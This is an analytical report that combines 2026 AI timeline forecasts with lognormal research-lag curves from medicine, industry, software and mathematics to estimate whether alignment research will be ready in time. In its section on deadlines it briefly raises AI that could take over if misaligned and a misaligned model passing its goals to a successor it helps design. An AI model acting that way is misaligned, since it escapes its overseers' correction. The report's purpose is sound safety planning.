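The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. The institute polled its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked the panel when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists.

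The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 2039 to 2065.

The condition makes the headline date earlier. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The broad forecast, in contrast, reaches 50% by 2038.

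Much of the difference may come from the forecasts using different milestones. AI could transform the world while still falling short in a few occupations or costing too much in others, and a majority of the panel might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived. In line with this, experts on the panel gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or of the rise of humans. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that they implied, and closer to Ord's view than the 2050 median suggests.

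The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only weak evidence about 2050, but it suggests the panel's dates are too late rather than too early.

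### Forecasts made since March 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and his group moved their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts about 1.5 years earlier, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. A reader quoting its charts on the AI Futures Project blog gives Kokotajlo's median as November 2028, with a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. On those figures, the half of the early forecast's probability that extends to 2030 would all fall before the end of 2028. In late November this was still the blog's latest forecast.

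Lifland and colleagues based the August forecast on three trends: the speed-up of programmers, the length of tasks, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

The August dates also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed development, the real dates would be later. Ord considers this a real possibility and, in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), argued that the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. The August forecast is therefore a reason to move the early lumps forward by a year or so, but perhaps not by the full amount.

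In the same interview, recorded in July, Ord's median forecast was still 2038, and the middle 80% of the distribution still ran from about 3 years to more than 100. Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it unlikely.

Other forecasts mostly moved earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin estimates that the year's evidence shortened his timeline by about a year. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who worked on learning from human preferences and on amplification, who wrote in March that timelines of 1 to 4 years were consistent with existing trends. On 4 September, a reader of the August update reported a Metaculus median for AGI of February 2033, which is between the medians of the early and broad forecasts.

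Wiblin still sees a real chance that AGI takes until the mid-2030s or longer. AI may learn tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, without becoming much better at open-ended work. Research might also speed up only modestly after AI takes it over, if computing power for experiments is scarce. By about 2030, the AI industry will be using so large a share of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by diverting chips from other products. These possibilities help explain the long right tail. Ord suspects that if rapid growth in computing power has not produced transformative AI by the early or mid-2030s, producing it will require new ideas, which could take decades.

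### When alignment research has to be ready

The early and broad forecasts describe slightly different events. Kokotajlo's milestone is about what AI can do, while Ord's is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. AI might match top experts some time before it has those effects. Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system could start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require, and that gaining it might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Some of the 8-year gap between the two medians may therefore come from the difference in definition.

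Alignment methods may have to be ready before this threshold, which Ord treats as the deadline. If Irving and colleagues are right that alignment has to happen during training, developers need the methods before they train the system that crosses the threshold. They may need the methods even earlier if AI does much of the research that leads to that system. Ord warns that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to the successor it helps to design, so models that automate AI research would also need to be trustworthy. Kokotajlo forecasts that the automated coder will arrive about a year before AI that matches top experts.

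Moving every lump of probability earlier allows for this. If alignment methods have to be ready two years before the milestone, the early forecast's 10% at 2027 moves to a deadline of 2025, which has already passed, and the broad forecast's median deadline becomes 2036.

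## Calculating the chance that research is ready in time

A line of research is in time if its start date plus its lag falls before transformative AI arrives. If the lag and the arrival date were both known, we could check this with simple addition. Cryptographers use a similar test, called Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) explains that people need to act when X + Y > Z, where X is the number of years data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until the quantum computer arrives. For example, if records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 5 years and the computer arrives in 12, the last records to use the old encryption will become readable 3 years before their secrecy period ends.

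In practice nobody knows Z. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* cites a comparison of four families of models for timing the switch. The models disagreed partly because they represented the quantum computer's arrival differently. For alignment research, the lag is also about as uncertain as the deadline, so the calculation has to combine a distribution of lags with a distribution of arrival dates. The combined estimates below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

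### From one arrival date to many

Suppose transformative AI were certain to arrive at the start of 2030. Research begun at the start of 2016 would have 14 years, so its chance of being ready in time would be the probability that a research lag is shorter than 14 years, say 25%.

Now suppose that 2030 and 2050 are equally likely. With 34 years available instead of 14, the probability that the lag is short enough might be 65%. Each date has a probability of one half, so the chance of being in time is

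0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 65% = 45%.

The same steps work for any number of dates. For each possible arrival date, take the probability that the lag is shorter than the time available, multiply it by the probability of that date, and add up the results. With six lumps of probability, the chance of being in time is

P = p₁ × F(a₁ − s) + p₂ × F(a₂ − s) + … + p₆ × F(a₆ − s).

Here s is the date the research began, a₁ to a₆ are the arrival dates, and p₁ to p₆ are their probabilities. F(t) is the probability that the lag is shorter than t years, among lines of research that do reach use.

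A smooth arrival distribution has infinitely many dates, so the sum becomes an integral:

P = ∫ F(a − s) g(a) da, for all dates a after s.

g(a) is the height of the arrival curve at date a, and g(a) da is the probability of arrival in a very short period around that date. Engineers use the same integral to find the chance that a component is stronger than the load on it when both vary. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) gives it as the probability that "stress" is below "strength". Here the lag is the stress and the time available is the strength.

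The formula assumes that the work is eventually used, so for a project that might fail, P has to be combined with the success fraction. It also assumes that the lag and the arrival date are independent, so learning one would tell you nothing about the other. The same F therefore appears in every term of the sum. The independence assumption would fail if AI sped up research, because lags would then shorten as transformative AI came closer.

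Apart Research made a similar calculation in 2022. At a gathering of fourteen people in London, everyone forecast when AGI would arrive, but very few had ever estimated when alignment would be solved. Those who gave a date settled on 2037. The group's post, *Safety timelines*, represented the date of a solution as a bell curve centred on that year, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then repeatedly drew one random date from that curve and another from a Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI. The solution came first in about 59% of the draws.

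Enough random draws give the same result as the integral, so the method was sound. The weak point was the 2037 date, which came from a few people's guesses. One commenter suggested starting instead from how long comparable research had taken in other fields, which is the approach here. Another reader of *Safety timelines* doubted that the two dates were independent, and the reply conceded that they could interact in many ways.

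### Fitting a curve to the medical lags

The backward study of highly cited medical treatments is a reasonable first source for F, because it starts from an identifiable publication or patent. Its median and quartiles, as quoted on Science-Based Medicine, give F at only three points: 25% at 14 years, 50% at 24 and 75% at 44. The calculation also uses other values, such as F(11) and F(17.5), so it needs a curve that passes close to all three points.

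A bell curve is unsuitable here because it is symmetrical, so quartiles of 14 and 44 would put the median at 29. Even with a median of 24, a bell curve with this interquartile range gives a 14% chance that the lag is less than zero. The bell curve in Apart Research's post has a milder version of this problem, since it implies a chance of about 7% that somebody had already solved alignment before 2022, though the post describes the curve as an illustration.

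A lognormal curve fits much better. It never goes below zero, and the ratio of its median to its lower quartile equals the ratio of its upper quartile to its median. Here the two ratios are close, since the median of 24 years is 1.71 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 1.83 times the median.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this shape. Lognormals arise when many small independent influences multiply, according to a University at Buffalo page on the distribution. A staff shortage or a hard technical problem might lengthen a project by a fifth, whether it would otherwise have taken 5 years or 50. But nobody has shown that research works this way, and the close match to the quartiles is the better argument for a lognormal.

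A lognormal has two parameters. One is the median, and the other is the spread parameter σ, the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm. Because the logarithm follows a bell curve, its quartiles are 1.349 standard deviations apart. Dividing the observed distance by that number gives

σ = (ln 44 − ln 14) / 1.349 = 1.145 / 1.349 ≈ 0.85.

Medical statisticians do much the same when a trial reports only its quartiles. *Minimum distance estimation of mean and standard deviation from reported quantiles* describes a formula for estimating the spread of a lognormal distribution, based partly on the difference between the logarithms of the quartiles.

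The probability that a lag is shorter than t years is then

F(t) = Φ(ln(t / 24) / 0.85),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. The fitted quartiles are 13.5 and 42.6 years, close to the real ones. The curve puts 10% of lags below 8 years and 10% above 71.

This curve is based on little data. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, gives the number of treatments as 32, so only about eight, a quarter of them, determine the fast end of the curve. The post also criticises choosing treatments by citations, which probably favours common or prominent diseases. Bone marrow transplants, genetic tests and important antibody drugs for cancer were all left out.

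Chance alone could also have moved the median. For a sample of 32 from a curve this wide, a rough 95% interval for the true median is 17 to 35 years.

### Research begun at the start of 2016

The start of 2016 is a convenient reference date because it lies between the agent foundations agenda and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The early forecast has a lump of 23% probability at 2030, for example, which leaves 14 years. For that lump, ln(14 / 24) / 0.85 is −0.634. The probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below −0.634 is 26.3%, so F(14) is 26.3%. Multiplying this by the lump's 23% probability gives 6.0%. The table repeats this calculation for every lump in the early forecast.

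| Arrival date | Probability | Years available | Chance the lag is shorter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 11 | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| 2028.5 | 17% | 12.5 | 22.1% | 3.8% |
| 2030 | 23% | 14 | 26.3% | 6.0% |
| 2033.5 | 26% | 17.5 | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| 2043 | 14% | 27 | 55.5% | 7.8% |
| 2061 | 10% | 45 | 77.0% | 7.7% |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **36%** |

The broad forecast gives a higher total.

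| Arrival date | Probability | Years available | Chance the lag is shorter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 12 | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| 2030 | 10% | 14 | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| 2034.5 | 30% | 18.5 | 38.0% | 11.4% |
| 2044 | 20% | 28 | 57.2% | 11.4% |
| 2074 | 20% | 58 | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| 2146 | 10% | 130 | 97.7% | 9.8% |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **54%** |

So if research from 2016 follows the medical lags and reaches use at all, it has a 36% chance of being ready in time on the early forecast and a 54% chance on the broad one. The late lumps of probability account for much of both figures. In the early forecast, transformative AI has only a 24% probability of arriving after January 2037, but that case accounts for 43% of the research's chance of being ready in time. In the broad forecast, arrival after 2038 accounts for 70% of that chance.

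Someone who can't choose between the forecasts can blend them. In the essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that combining the forecasts three experts made in 2023 is a reasonable approach. *Exact calculation of inequality probabilities* (Cook, 2009) shows that the probability for a blend is the weighted average of the probabilities for its parts. With equal weight on the early and broad forecasts, the chance that the research is ready in time is 45%.

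The choice of curve hardly affects these results. The log-logistic and the Weibull are two other lopsided curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. With the same median and the same ratio between quartiles, they give 36% and 38% on the early forecast, and 54% and 56% on the broad forecast.

The early forecast's last lump is dated 2061, which was a guess, but changing that date also has little effect on the total. Moving the lump to 2051, the earliest possible date, lowers the total to 35%. Moving it to a date late enough for all useful research to be ready raises the total to 39%.

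The small sample matters far more. Under the early forecast, a median lag of 17 years would raise the chance to 51%, and a median of 35 years would lower it to 23%. Under the broad forecast, the chances would be 67% and 41%. These ranges reflect only random variation in which treatments were in the study, not uncertainty about whether medicine is a good guide to alignment.

The start date has a moderate effect. The agent foundations agenda, which started at the end of 2014, has a 39% chance of being ready in time on the early forecast and 56% on the broad one. For amplification, which started in October 2018, the chances are 30% and 49%. Each year of delay lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points, a bit more on the early forecast.

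Moving every deadline earlier has the same effect as starting the research later. If developers need alignment methods two years before transformative AI arrives, the chances for research from 2016 fall to 32% and 51%. Moving the early forecast's lumps a year earlier, to reflect the August update from Lifland and colleagues, would lower the chance under that forecast from 36% to 34%.

### Why a single arrival date gives the wrong answer

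The full sum for the broad forecast gives a 54% chance that the research is ready in time. Using only the forecast's median arrival date of 2038, which leaves 22 years, gives F(22), or 46%.

The difference arises because the forecast extends only about a decade before 2038 but many decades after it. If transformative AI arrives before 2038, the average chance that the research is ready in time is 32%, which is 14 percentage points below 46%. If it arrives after 2038, the average chance is 76%, or 30 points above 46%. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is higher than 46%.

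The same is true of the early forecast. Using only its median of 2030 gives a 26% chance that research from 2016 is ready in time, while using the full distribution gives 36%. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's whole forecast but reasons only from the median will therefore be too pessimistic about that research.

Using the average arrival date is no better. The average of the broad lumps is 2054, which would give a 71% chance. This is far too high, because the last lump's late date raises the average but hardly affects the chance. Moving that lump from 2146 to 2246 would make the average 10 years later but add at most 0.2 percentage points to the chance.

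### How a less predictable lag can help

On the early forecast, a wider spread of lags raises the chance that research is ready in time. If the median lag were still 24 years but σ were 0.4 instead of 0.85, the middle half of lags would run from about 18 to 31 years, and the chance would fall from 36% to 27%.

| Arrival date | Probability | Chance the lag is shorter, σ = 0.4 | Chance the lag is shorter, σ = 0.85 |
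|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| 2028.5 | 17% | 5.1% | 22.1% |
| 2030 | 23% | 8.9% | 26.3% |
| 2033.5 | 26% | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| 2043 | 14% | 61.6% | 55.5% |
| 2061 | 10% | 94.2% | 77.0% |
| **Chance of being in time** | | **27%** | **36%** |

Research with a 24-year lag would be ready in 2040. The first four dates in the table, which have a combined probability of 76%, come before that. Research has to be unusually fast to be ready by any of them, and unusually fast research is more common when lags vary a lot. For the two later dates, more variation reduces the chance of being ready in time, because the main danger is then an unusually long lag. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2061, a predictable lag would be much better.

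On the broad forecast, the two effects nearly cancel, and the chance is 52% with a spread of 0.4 and 54% with a spread of 0.85. The median deadline in that forecast is 2038, about the same as the median completion date. With no spread, so that every lag is exactly 24 years, the chance is 24% on the early forecast and 50% on the broad one.

This makes the fast end of the lag distribution very important, but that end is based on about eight treatments. The spread of 0.85 may also be too wide, because the medical study combined claims that held up with claims that later failed. The two groups have very different medians (17 and 44 years), so combining them widens the overall distribution even if lags vary less within each group.

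A narrower spread would lower the estimate if the median stayed at 24 years. But leaving out the failed claims would also shorten the median, which would raise the estimate, so correcting only the spread or only the median would be misleading.

### How the odds looked in 2016

The early and broad forecasts date from 2026, but people had different expectations when the research programmes were starting. We can use the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers to calculate how the odds would have looked then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey's combined forecast, which gave machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

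This case has a shortcut, because the lag and the wait for AI both start in 2016. Cook's note gives a formula for the chance that one bell-curve quantity exceeds another. One positive number is larger than another exactly when its logarithm is larger, so the formula also works for two lognormals:

P = Φ( ln(m_T / m_L) / √(σ_T² + σ_L²) ).

Here m_L and σ_L are the median and spread parameter of the lag, and m_T and σ_T are those of the wait for AI. The formula comes from subtracting the logarithm of the lag from the logarithm of the wait. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean ln m_T − ln m_L and variance σ_L² + σ_T². The research is ready in time when the difference is above zero.

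The lag has a median of 24 years and a spread of 0.85, as before. For the wait, the 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so

σ_T = ln(45 / 9) / 1.28 ≈ 1.26.

Putting these in gives

P = Φ( ln(45 / 24) / √(1.26² + 0.85²) ) = Φ(0.629 / 1.52) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 66%.

Based on the average machine-learning researcher's forecast in 2016, the chance that the research would be ready in time was therefore about two in three. Based on the 2026 forecasts, the chance for the same research, with the same assumed lag, is 36% or 54%. The difference is partly because forecasters now predict earlier dates and partly because the forecasts use different milestones.

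The 66% figure depends on which forecast is used. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the averaged answer was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. With this forecast, the same formula gives 84%.

Forecasts also varied by region: respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected this in 74. If both groups had the same spread as the whole sample, the chance that research is ready in time would be 56% using the Asian group's forecast and 77% using the North American group's.

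The shortcut doesn't work for the early and broad forecasts, because their waits start in March 2026 while the research lag starts in 2016. Ten years plus a lognormal wait is not lognormal, so these forecasts need the full sum or an integral on a computer.

### Research still unused at the end of 2026

None of the figures so far accounts for whether research from 2016 has already been put to use. If a line of that research is still not in practical use at the end of 2026, its lag must be longer than 11 years, which rules out the shortest 17.9% of lags in the distribution.

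The remaining 82.1% has to be scaled up so that it adds to 100%. The chance that the lag is shorter than t years, given that it is longer than 11, is

(F(t) − F(11)) / (1 − F(11)).

For arrival in 2030, for example, this is (26.3% − 17.9%) / 82.1%, or about 10%, where it used to be 26%. None of the lumps in either forecast comes before the start of 2027, so the same adjustment works on the totals:

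Early forecast: (36.3% − 17.9%) / 82.1% ≈ 22%

Broad forecast: (54.3% − 17.9%) / 82.1% ≈ 44%

The drop is large on the early forecast because half of the original 36% came from the possibility that the research would already be in use by now. The first lump, at 2027, no longer contributes anything, since research that isn't yet in use can't meet a deadline that has arrived. If that lump were removed because transformative AI hasn't come, and the others were scaled up, the 22% would rise to 25%.

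Research that has already gone 11 years without reaching use has a median lag of 29 years instead of 24, so its median completion date also moves from 2040 to 2045. A project that begins at the start of 2027 has a median completion date of 2051. The older research is therefore about 6 years ahead at the median, although it began 11 years earlier.

The older research is still more likely to be ready in time, with a 22% chance on the early forecast and 44% on the broad one, compared with 13% and 35% for a project begun at the start of 2027.

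But this comparison assumes that both projects are eventually used, which is harder to accept for the older one. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, technologies that had led to no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one. An alignment method that researchers are testing on real AI systems after 11 years is in a better position than those technologies were. If a method is still only theoretical after that long, the delay is probably evidence that it will never be used, and the 22% and 44% do not include that risk.

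## How the estimate depends on the field used for comparison

The estimates of 36% and 54% assume that alignment research moves at the same speed as medical research. To see how much this matters, we can repeat the calculation with typical lags from other studies, changing only the median and keeping the start date at 2016 and the spread at 0.85.

*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) found the shortest lag, an average of 7 years from academic research to the industrial products that used it. Morris and colleagues examined the often-quoted average of 17 years for health research. The median for highly cited treatments is 24 years, and McNamee and colleagues found the longest lag, a median of 36 years for new drugs.

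| Median lag | What it measures | Early forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Academic research to industrial product | 83% | 90% |
| 17 years | Health research to practice | 51% | 67% |
| 24 years | First publication on a treatment to a highly cited article | 36% | 54% |
| 36 years | Take-off of research on a drug's target to approval | 22% | 40% |

Using the shortest lag instead of the longest raises the chance that the research pays off in time by 61 percentage points under the early forecast and 50 under the broad one. Switching from the early forecast to the broad one with the same lag raises it by only 7 to 18 points.

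That comparison is a little unfair, because other forecasters expect transformative AI later than either Kokotajlo or Ord. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a median of around 2057 for AGI. If we represent the panel's forecast as a 20% probability on each of 2034, 2045, 2057, 2080 and 2120, research with a 24-year median lag has a 70% chance of paying off in time. Including the panel widens the gap between forecasters to between 12 and 34 percentage points, depending on the lag, so the choice of field still matters more than the choice of forecaster, but not overwhelmingly.

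The table treats 7 and 17 years as medians, but both are averages. In a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.85, the average is e^(0.85²/2), or about 1.44, times the median. An average of 17 years therefore implies a median of about 12, which raises the chances from 51% and 67% to 66% and 78%. But Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* gives a median of 16.5 years for the treatments whose claims held up, which is close to the 17 used in the table.

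The choice of field matters much less for research that is still unused. If the median lag is 7 years, 70% of the lines of research from 2016 that are ever used should have come into use before 2027, so a line that hasn't is evidently slower than most.

| Median lag | Already in use by the start of 2027 | Chance if still unused, early forecast | Chance if still unused, broad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
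| 7 years | 70% | 44% | 68% |
| 17 years | 30% | 29% | 52% |
| 24 years | 18% | 22% | 44% |
| 36 years | 8% | 15% | 35% |

For this research, changing the comparison field shifts the estimate by 29 to 33 percentage points, while changing the forecast shifts it by 20 to 24. The estimate in the 7-year row is high mostly because it counts research that should already be in use, and anyone can check whether it is.

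### Is alignment like medicine?

Medical lags include time for licensing trials, which alignment doesn't have. A company can put a new training method into its next model without a regulator's approval. But trials explain only a small part of the medical lag. In the data from McNamee and colleagues, the median time from the first clinical trial to approval was 8 years out of 36. With a median lag of 28 years instead of 36, the chance of being in time rises from 22% to 30% on the early forecast and from 40% to 49% on the broad one. Most of the lag comes from earlier research, and there's no obvious reason why alignment researchers could skip the equivalent.

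Without trials, a company can also adopt a method that doesn't work. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) describes how, in ordinary software, many companies took up the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving how organisations develop software, well before anyone began to measure its effects. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs, for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence about their benefits. An alignment method that companies adopt early would not really count as being in time if it failed on a more capable system.

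A better reason to doubt the comparison is that medical researchers don't always need to understand a disease before they can treat it. McNamee and colleagues classified 34 of their 138 drugs as "phenotypic", meaning researchers found them by screening for useful biological effects without needing to know the mechanism. For 17 of these, it was still unclear from the scientific literature which molecule the drug acts on. The other 104 were either aimed at a known target or based on biological molecules such as antibodies and natural proteins.

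Alignment research is similarly divided. Learning from human preferences can change how a model behaves without explaining what happens inside it, while in agent foundations and much of interpretability, researchers try to gain understanding first. The 36-year lag starts with research on a drug's target, so it is a better guide to the second kind of research.

Research lags also vary within medicine. McNamee and Ledley found an average lag of 44 years for cancer drugs. If we treated that average as a median, the chances would fall to 16% and 34%.

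### Is it like industrial research?

Mansfield's 7-year estimate comes from a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries, including information processing and chemicals. Mansfield called the study's 15-year limit on the age of the research very conservative, and acknowledged that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, thought it too short.

By our estimate, the 15-year limit does not change the chances much. If lags follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.85, an overall median of 8.5 years would produce an average of 7 years among the lags shorter than 15. Using 8.5 years instead of 7 lowers the chances from 83% and 90% to 78% and 87%.

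However, the same 15-year limit makes it hard to tell a fast field from a slow one. In a field with a true median of 24 years, the lags shorter than 15 years would average only 9.5 years. A difference of 2.5 years in the measured average could therefore correspond to a nearly threefold difference in the median. The result is sensitive to small errors in the firms' answers and to the assumed shape of the curve. AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of Mansfield's later update, reports that the lag fell significantly in the period 1986 to 1994, but the update also covered only research from the previous 15 years.

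Even a perfect measurement would mostly describe research that was already close to a product. The firms in the sample knew what they wanted to make and could recognise a useful result. Some alignment research is also close to a product, because AI companies want models that follow instructions. But research on how to correct a system smarter than its operators had no product to improve in 2016.

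### Is it like software?

In the main historical study of software research, technologies took an average of 17 years to go from the formulation of a concept to being ready to spread through the technical community. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest took 23. The study, Redwine and Riddle (1985), whose results Pfleeger describes, traced technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and formal verification. People often expect software research to reach use faster than this because copying a program costs almost nothing.

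This range is far narrower than the one in medicine and implies a spread parameter of roughly 0.2. With that spread and a median of 17 years, the chance that research pays off in time is 43% on the early forecast and 72% on the broad one, compared with 51% and 67% in the table. Software research that never takes less than 11 years would be very unlikely to meet a deadline in the 2020s, but it would almost certainly be ready by the 2040s.

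A technology is first used before it is ready to spread, though. Pfleeger adds that a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available after it was developed. If the 17 years include those 7.5, development took about 9.5 years. A median of 9.5 years, with the original spread of 0.85, gives chances of 74% and 84%. This shorter lag may be more relevant to alignment, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a method can matter before it reaches thousands of software teams.

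Research on responsible AI, which covers topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability, is closer to alignment in subject and date. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that responsible AI papers took more than 8 years on average to reach patents and far less time to reach code repositories. But the study counts a paper as reaching a repository when somebody first stars or forks the repository on GitHub, which means little more than bookmarking or copying the code. For machine learning ideas more broadly, Cao and colleagues found average lags to patents ranging from 10 years in computer vision to 17 at general AI conferences.

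The strongest argument for a short lag is that an AI company can use its own research. Most science passes from one organisation to another before it is used. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), universities and nonprofit institutions produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while most of the patents citing them came from companies. In the study by Cao and colleagues, only 13.9% of patents cited an inventor's own research. The lag for those patents was under 6.3 years, close to the 7-year row of the table.

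The effect of company authors reported in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* fits the same pattern. Pfleeger also cites a review of technology transfer methods in which personal contact between developer and user was the most common and most effective. A researcher who works near the team training the next model already has that contact.

All of this helps only if the company has a model to try the method on, so the argument for a short lag is good for work on trained models but weak for work on systems that don't exist yet.

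### Is it like mathematics?

Agent foundations is closer to mathematics than to the other fields. Its researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, and those theorems are several steps from anything an engineer could use. Patents are less likely to directly cite papers in mathematics than papers in any other field.

That doesn't necessarily make mathematics slower than medicine. Kellogg Insight reports that indirect links between papers and patents typically formed within 20 years, and that mathematics had substantial links of this kind. But a chain of citations from a patent to a mathematics paper doesn't show that the invention needed the mathematics. Among papers with at least one citation, 80% connect to a later patent in this way, so a link is weak evidence that a particular result was useful.

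Mathematical work can also spread quickly. Morris and colleagues cite a study of new statistical techniques in health research, which found that papers introducing a technique took 4 to 6 years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining one could collect 500 in the same time. These techniques had ready users because medical researchers already had data to analyse. Agent foundations had no such users in 2014, and Soares and Fallenstein expected part of the work to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems were being developed.

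The 36-year lag may fit this kind of research better than it first seems. Adding it to the date of a founding paper usually counts the early groundwork twice. But the agent foundations agenda was largely a list of open problems, which is closer to early groundwork than to a paper describing a new drug. Much less of the 36 years had therefore passed by 2014 than would usually have passed by the time of a founding paper.

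### Mixing fields by weight

When no single field fits, we can weight each field by the probability that alignment research will have a similar lag. The chance that the research pays off in time is then the weighted average of the chances estimated from each field.

Take a programme of research on trained models inside an AI company. Suppose there is a 50% probability that it behaves like industrial research with a 7-year median, a 30% probability that it behaves like research with a 17-year median, and a 20% probability that it needs decades of groundwork and has a 36-year median. These weights are a judgement based on the arguments above and not a measurement. On the early forecast, the chance is

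0.5 × 83% + 0.3 × 51% + 0.2 × 22% ≈ 61%.

On the broad forecast, the same weights give 73%.

Averaging the medians instead of using the mixture gives a different answer. The weighted average of 7, 17 and 36 years is 15.8 years, and a single lag distribution with that median gives chances of 54% and 69%. The mixture has a median of about 12 years and describes a programme that is probably fast but might be very slow, rather than one that probably takes a middling time.

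The difference becomes very large if one field is very slow. Suppose the slowest field had a median of 100 years instead of 36. The average of the medians would rise to 28.6 years, and under the early forecast, the chance of research paying off in time calculated from that average would fall from 54% to about 30%. The mixture estimate would fall by at most 4 percentage points, because the slowest field contributed only 4 points to it.

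The weights should also change as evidence comes in. If the programme began in 2016 and is still unused at the end of 2026, it is less likely to belong to the fast field. The update multiplies each weight by the probability that research in that field would still be unused after 11 years, then scales the results to add up to 100%. This lowers the weight on the 7-year field from 50% to 27% and raises the weight on the 36-year field from 20% to 34%. The chance of being in time falls to 28% on the early forecast and 50% on the broad one.

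Theoretical research needs its own estimate because it has less access to the fast route through a company's own models. The medians of 24 and 36 years describe it better than the 7-year median. The rows for those medians give theoretical work from 2016 a chance of 22% to 36% on the early forecast and 40% to 54% on the broad one. If the work is still unused at the end of 2026, those ranges fall to 15% to 22% and 35% to 44%. Its success fraction is probably lower too, since patents cite theory less often than other research. A single figure for all alignment research, somewhere around 45% on the early forecast, would understate the chance for applied programmes and overstate it for theoretical ones.

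## What changes if AI speeds up research

The estimates so far assume that a year of research achieves as much in 2030 as it did in 2016. They also treat the lag and the arrival date as independent. But AI that is almost good enough to transform the world will probably be good at research too, so lags may shorten as transformative AI gets close. The measured lags come from research that people did without such help, so they may overstate how long the remaining work will take.

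### Counting effective research years

An effective research year is the amount of research that people used to get through in an ordinary year. Suppose that research runs four times as fast from the start of 2027. Work begun at the start of 2016 has 11 ordinary years behind it by then, and every later year counts as four. If transformative AI arrives at date a, the work has had

11 + 4 × (a − 2027)

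effective years. For arrival in 2030, that is 23 years instead of 14. On the lag curve fitted to medical treatments, which has a median of 24 years, the chance that the research is ready rises from 26% to 48%. The table does the same for every date in the early forecast.

| Arrival date | Probability | Effective years | Chance without speed-up | Chance with speed-up | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
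| 2027 | 10% | 11 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 2028.5 | 17% | 17 | 22% | 34% | 12 |
| 2030 | 23% | 23 | 26% | 48% | 22 |
| 2033.5 | 26% | 37 | 35% | 69% | 34 |
| 2043 | 14% | 75 | 56% | 91% | 35 |
| 2061 | 10% | 147 | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **36%** | **59%** | **23** |

On the broad forecast, the same speed-up raises the chance from 54% to 78%.

If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2027, there is no time for the speed-up to help. The gain is largest, at about 38 points, for arrival around 2038. It shrinks for later arrivals because most of the research that will ever be used would be ready by then even without the speed-up. For arrival in 2146, where the broad forecast's last lump of probability falls, the gain is only 2 points.

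The factor of four is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Speed-up from 2027 | Early forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 54% |
| 2 times | 47% | 66% |
| 4 times | 59% | 78% |
| 10 times | 75% | 90% |

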